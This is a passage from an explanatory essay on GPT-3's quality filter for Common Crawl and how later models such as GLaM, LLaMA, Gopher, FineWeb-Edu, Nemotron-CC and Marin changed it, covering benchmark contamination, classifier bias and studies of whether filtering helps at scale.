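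OpenAI dropped the Children's Book Test and four tests that measure how well a model predicts Wikipedia text. GPT-3's training data contained almost all of their text, which left too few clean examples to give a reliable score. OpenAI instead used the Penn Tree Bank, a collection of text older than the modern web.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their whole analysis is limited because the clean examples may be easier or harder than the flagged ones. If the clean examples are easier, that could offset the effect of memorisation on the scores and hide it. The researchers thought this unlikely to have happened across so many benchmarks, especially as small models showed much the same differences as large ones. That is a reasonable argument about the benchmarks as a group, but it does not show whether memorisation affected a single benchmark such as PIQA.

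### How quality filters can add to contamination

Filtering for quality can itself make contamination worse, as Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaperon*, a study of French and English language models. If a filter favours pages that look like test questions, those pages become a larger share of what remains:

increase = share of test pages kept ÷ share of all pages kept

Godey and colleagues hid 35 test questions with their answers among 99,965 ordinary web documents, then ranked all 100,000 documents with four quality classifiers. The questions came from MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions). The DCLM classifier, which developers used to filter training data for the open model OLMo 2, placed every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5 percent. Keeping only that top 5 percent would make such questions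 about 20 times as common in the filtered data as in the original set.

The probable cause is the DCLM classifier's training text. Its positive examples were artificial instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Both resemble a test question followed by a worked solution. A classifier trained to find educational pages also ranked the test questions high. The Gaperon team's classifier, trained on more general judgements such as accuracy, clarity and grammar, did not favour them much.

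The researchers also found the exact wording of 24 percent of MMLU's questions in OLMo 2's training data, compared with 1 percent for the first OLMo. The filter may explain only part of that increase, because the two models' data differed in other ways, and some matches were generic phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" All ten models they tested scored 4 to 8 points higher overall on the matched questions. As with PIQA, they could not tell whether the models had memorised those questions or whether those questions were easier.

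Godey and colleagues decided not to remove benchmark text from their own training data. They doubted that removing it was in their interest, because they would be comparing their models with others whose developers had not removed it thoroughly.

Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same experiment on GPT-3's classifier. Its positive examples were Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, so it probably favoured questions with answers less strongly. But it may well have favoured the kind of text that test writers draw on. OpenAI kept about 1.3 percent of its Common Crawl text, so a page that was certain to pass would have made up as much as 77 times its original share of the text. In most cases, that would have given GPT-3 more background text, not the answers to test questions, which fits what OpenAI found when it inspected the matches for DROP.

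## What later models kept and changed

Much of the standard method for preparing training data is older than GPT-3, which often gets the credit for it. The method is to start from Common Crawl, filter it, remove duplicates and mix in curated sources. C4 and CCNet had both cleaned and deduplicated Common Crawl in 2019, and WebText had already used Reddit votes as a test of quality. For GPT-3, OpenAI added a classifier trained on text it considered good, random sampling that let some low-scoring pages through, and weights that favoured the sources it trusted. Later developers soon dropped the random sampling. Most kept a classifier but chose very different criteria for it.

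### Models that copied the filter

The Pile, which the volunteer research group EleutherAI released at the end of 2020, was an early dataset to copy GPT-3's filtering method. EleutherAI scored Common Crawl pages with a fastText classifier trained on an open imitation of WebText, then decided which to keep by comparing each score with a random number drawn from a Pareto distribution. But these pages made up only 18 percent of the Pile. The other 21 sources included medical papers, court opinions and computer code.

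Google followed OpenAI more closely. In *GLaM*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe a model with 1.2 trillion parameters that uses about 97 billion of them for each token. Like OpenAI, they trained a linear classifier on hashed word features. They used Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as positive examples, and chose which pages to keep with a random draw from a Pareto distribution. They credit Brown and colleagues for the approach. The filter reduced about 7 trillion tokens of web text to 143 billion, or 2 percent, close to the 1.3 percent that OpenAI probably kept.

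OpenAI had weighted its filtered pages down, but Google weighted its own up, from 9 percent of the available tokens to 42 percent of the mix, while 650 billion tokens of news got a weight of 2 percent. Google chose the weights partly by how well a small model did on each source and partly to avoid oversampling small sources such as Wikipedia. It is hard to see how the weights achieved the second aim, because at a weight of 6 percent, a run of 600 billion tokens goes through GLaM's 3 billion Wikipedia tokens twelve times.

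Du and colleagues also tested the effect of filtering, an experiment missing from "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners". They trained a smaller GLaM on filtered and then on unfiltered web pages, with the same settings and weights. The filtered version did consistently better, and the gain was larger on tasks where the model writes an answer than on tasks where it picks one. This is the best direct evidence that a filter of GPT-3's kind helps. It covers only one model size and one level of strictness, so it doesn't conflict with Gao's finding that a milder filter can do better still.

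Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, reused much of GLaM's data and again sampled web pages according to a classifier's score. Web pages fell to 27 percent of the training mix, because social media conversations made up half of it.

### Models that chose pages in other ways

Meta's LLaMA (2023) relied on Common Crawl more than GPT-3 did. Pages processed with CCNet made up 67 percent of its training mix, and C4, which also comes from Common Crawl, made up another 15 percent. Meta trained a linear classifier to recognize pages like those that Wikipedia articles cite as references, and discarded every page that the classifier did not place in that group. LLaMA's cleaning therefore follows Facebook's earlier work and shares only the general idea of a reference corpus with GPT-3's.

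DeepMind decided against a quality classifier for Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model of 2021, because it worried that one trained on Wikipedia or on pages linked from Reddit would favour some groups of people and erase dialects. Gururangan and colleagues later found much the same problem in their tests on school newspapers. DeepMind instead wrote rules, including one that drops pages in which too many lines or phrases repeat and another that requires at least two common English words, such as "the" or "with". These rules can still discard unusual writing, but anyone can read them to see what they remove. DeepMind applied them to its own web collection, which made up 48 percent of Gopher's training mix, and added C4 at 10 percent.

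The RefinedWeb team, at the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took the same position in 2023. It used a trained model only to identify languages and otherwise relied on rules and heavy deduplication, again because of concern about bias. It also disputed the need for curated sources, arguing that curation takes a lot of labour and would not keep up with models that need trillions of tokens. Models trained on RefinedWeb alone matched or beat models trained on the Pile. The institute still used some curated sources for Falcon-40B, its main model that year, which got about 18 percent of its text from books, conversations, code and technical writing.

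The share of web data in training sets still varies widely. *SwaFlow* (2026) reports that Common Crawl has a weight of 76 percent in Dolma 3 Mix, the data used to train the open OLMo 3 models. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), English and multilingual web pages together make up 40 percent of the 23.8 trillion training tokens, and code makes up nearly as much.

| Model or data set | Year | Share of crawled web pages |
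|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 60% |
| The Pile | 2020 | 18% |
| Gopher | 2021 | 58% |
| GLaM | 2021 | 42% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 27% |
| LLaMA | 2023 | 82% |
| Falcon-40B | 2023 | 82% |
| Dolma 3 Mix | 2025 | 76% |
| Beam | 2026 | 40% |

The table leaves out pages collected through Reddit links, which would add 22 percentage points to GPT-3's figure. It shows no trend, and other developers evidently did not feel bound to copy GPT-3's 60 percent. Unlike OpenAI, Beam's developers repeated their English web text, going through it 1.5 times on average.

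### From Wikipedia to worked answers

In 2024 the DCLM project, a large collaboration on training data, directly tested GPT-3's choice of reference corpus. The researchers trained four fastText classifiers, each with different positive examples, kept the 10 percent of pages that each classifier scored highest, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each filtered dataset. One set of positive examples approximated GPT-3's reference corpora with Wikipedia, books and an open copy of WebText. The core score below averages 22 tasks and is adjusted so that guessing scores 0, while guessing on MMLU scores 25.

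| Positive examples | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Approximation of GPT-3's corpora | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Open copy of WebText | 34.7 | 25.0 |

GPT-3's mixture scored higher on the core tasks than Wikipedia or WebText alone, which suggests OpenAI was right to combine them. It scored 3.5 points lower than the artificial instructions and Reddit explanations. The result is weak evidence about OpenAI's exact method, because DCLM used a score cutoff instead of a random draw and had already cleaned and deduplicated the pages. The instructions and explanations also had an advantage because they resembled the tests, most of which are questions.

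FineWeb-Edu, also from 2024, filters pages by educational value and uses no reference corpus. Its developers used the language model Llama 3 70B to grade several hundred thousand pages from 0 to 5, adding points as a page met more criteria. Running a model that large over the whole web would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller one to predict the grades and kept pages that scored at least 3. That left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the full FineWeb collection of Penedo and colleagues. In their tests, training on the smaller set raised accuracy on MMLU from 33 to 37 percent.

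Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much grading documents for educational value differs in practice from grading them for resemblance to Wikipedia. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and average scores went up in all 26 subject areas. According to the paper's abstract, about 7 percent of documents went from rejected to accepted. In its detailed results, the figure is 6 percent for FineWeb-Edu and over 7 percent for a similar classifier from Nvidia.

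Part of the problem was the grades that the classifier learned from. Human annotators who applied the same criteria to 100 documents gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than the language model did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked documents whose scores changed a lot with rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. The reversed decisions may also not all be mistakes, because rewriting a cluttered page into clear paragraphs may well make it better training text, even if it adds no facts. Deliberate misuse is more worrying, since someone who wants a false claim in a model's training data could improve its chances of inclusion by writing it in the style of an encyclopedia article.

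### Filters that keep more

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Nvidia, argued that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM discard about 90 percent of their data, which is too much for models like Llama 3.1 that train on 15 trillion tokens. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 was at least as strict, but it still left more web text than OpenAI used.

Nvidia's remedy was to combine several classifiers, so that a page could qualify in more than one way, and to rely less on hand-written rules. It also had language models rewrite pages, in some cases in the style of Wikipedia, and so used in production what Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz treat as a weakness. The resulting collection, Nemotron-CC, has 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic. Su and colleagues report that it can supply four times as much text as DCLM at similar quality, or that a high-quality subset can raise MMLU by more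 than 5 points. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, nearly half of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 5 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, but only half a point higher on average across ten tasks.

More developers have since adopted this approach. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), the team scored 7.75 billion web documents with three classifiers, sorted each classifier's scores into 20 levels and used the highest level to set each document's quality tier. A page that only one classifier rates highly can therefore still reach the top tier, whereas OpenAI's single score would usually have excluded it.

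Other developers no longer build a filter themselves. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes a family of small models, combined DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and the Common Crawl part of Dolma 3, and trained no quality classifier of its own. All three sets come from Common Crawl, so removing duplicates within and between sources shrank the pool by 11.6 percent.

Open Athena's Marin project went furthest in replacing OpenAI's judgement about weights with measurement. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team gathered 152 open data sets and sorted the documents into 200 groups by topic and quality. The team then trained about 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark scores from the weights. Low-quality groups can stay in the mix at a low weight, which serves some of the purpose of OpenAI's random draw.

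Like GPT-3, Marin and MobileLLM-R2 still search for test questions by matching 13-word sequences, but they delete the whole document when they find a match. For MobileLLM-R2, this removed 0.4 percent of the tokens.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the gains from better data and better model designs by training combinations of designs and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Moving from the oldest data to the newest helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power, while better model designs helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about a thirty-thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and they measured success mostly with multiple-choice questions. The small scale and the choice of test probably both favour filtered data.

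### Whether large models need a filter

Every filter so far rests on the assumption that some of the web does more harm than good. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this assumption by training on Common Crawl with no filter. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions. Selecting only English pages kept 28 percent of the text, Gopher's repetition rules 45 percent, the rule about common English words 50 percent, an imitation of RefinedWeb 13 percent, and the full DCLM method 2.1 percent. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times, for as long as more training seemed to help.

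With little computing power, the unfiltered sample was the worst choice. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, seemed unlikely ever to do better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on data from any of the four milder filters. But models with at least 330 million parameters, when trained long enough on the unfiltered sample, had a lower loss than those trained on any filtered version. The loss was an average over three collections of clean English text, including FineWeb-Edu, so the unfiltered sample was better training data for these models even for the kind of text that the filters select.

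Mohri and colleagues deliberately made the data worse to see where this would stop. They added other web pages with the words in random order, up to eight times the amount of the original sample. Small models did worse. Models with 330 million parameters eventually did better with the scrambled pages than without them, except at the largest amount, where training ended before this could happen. A page that mentions "France" and "Paris" still connects the two when its words are out of order. The researchers suggest that a large model can handle bad text in parts of the network that do not interfere with the rest, while a small one lacks the capacity to keep them separate.

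They expect the lasting damage to come from text that looks normal but is wrong. In a small check on four exam subjects, Common Crawl pages that supported the correct answer were at least ten times as common as pages that contradicted it.

This doesn't mean OpenAI was wrong to filter, because larger collections need larger models and more passes before unfiltered text gives better results. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Extrapolating to a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers estimate that filtering would stop helping at around 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs and 3 million times the amount used to train GPT-3. One of their two estimates assumes four passes through the pool,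 which would imply a model of roughly 170 trillion parameters, a thousand times GPT-3's size.

The estimate extrapolates from 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion, and small samples contain far fewer duplicates than the whole archive. RefinedWeb was also the only filter in the larger comparisons. The general finding, that the right strictness depends on how much computing power a developer has relative to the available text, is more convincing than the specific number.

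*Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory. If the text a model trains on and the text it should predict have the same objective, curation can speed up training but can't improve the final result. If the objectives differ, curation can improve the final result. On this account, the choice of target, which for OpenAI was the reference corpora, matters more than the filtering method.

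*Atlantic-CC*, a data set from December 2026, instead uses far more computing power on each page. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) gives a language model a written description of useful training text. The model reads a page's raw HTML, then either turns it into clean text or discards it. From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this method yields 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC. Models of up to 2.9 billion parameters predicted test text up to 12.9 percent better when trained on those tokens than when trained on DCLM or Nemotron-CC.

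Three small models in sequence were then trained to imitate the large one, which reduced the computation enough to apply the method to the whole web. Their decisions about what to keep matched the large model's 94.6 percent of the time, and prediction improved by a further 5 to 9 percent. The finished set has 17.1 trillion tokens, more than forty times as many as OpenAI's filtered Common Crawl. If the yield figures hold at scale, much of what DCLM discarded was usable text that its tools had extracted badly or scored too low. It is still unclear how filtered pages compare with unfiltered ones at very high computing budgets.

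### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) does not name Common Crawl or include a table of data sources like the one for GPT-3. It says that the training text included public data, such as internet data, and data licensed from other companies. It also says that OpenAI was withholding details of the data set for competitive and safety reasons. The report gives more detail about checks for contamination. OpenAI no longer matched 13-word sequences and instead searched the training data for three random 50-character pieces of each test question.

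The system card for GPT-5 (2025) adds a category of text that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate, and it mentions filtering for quality. It does not say what counts as quality or how much of the data is web text.

New laws may lead developers to disclose a little more. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources or owners and whether they cleaned it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to list in a template the large public data sets they used and the main websites they crawled. Such a summary could confirm that a model used Common Crawl, but neither law requires developers to publish the weights or the reference corpus, the parts of GPT-3's recipe needed to compare it with a newer one.

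Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the company used Common Crawl for GPT-4 and its successors, scored pages against a reference corpus, or kept a few low-scoring ones. The recipe's later history is therefore known mostly from models whose developers publish their data. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, writes that the largest companies seem to have moved to their own crawlers, while open models such as Marin and Nvidia's Nemotron still depend on Common Crawl.
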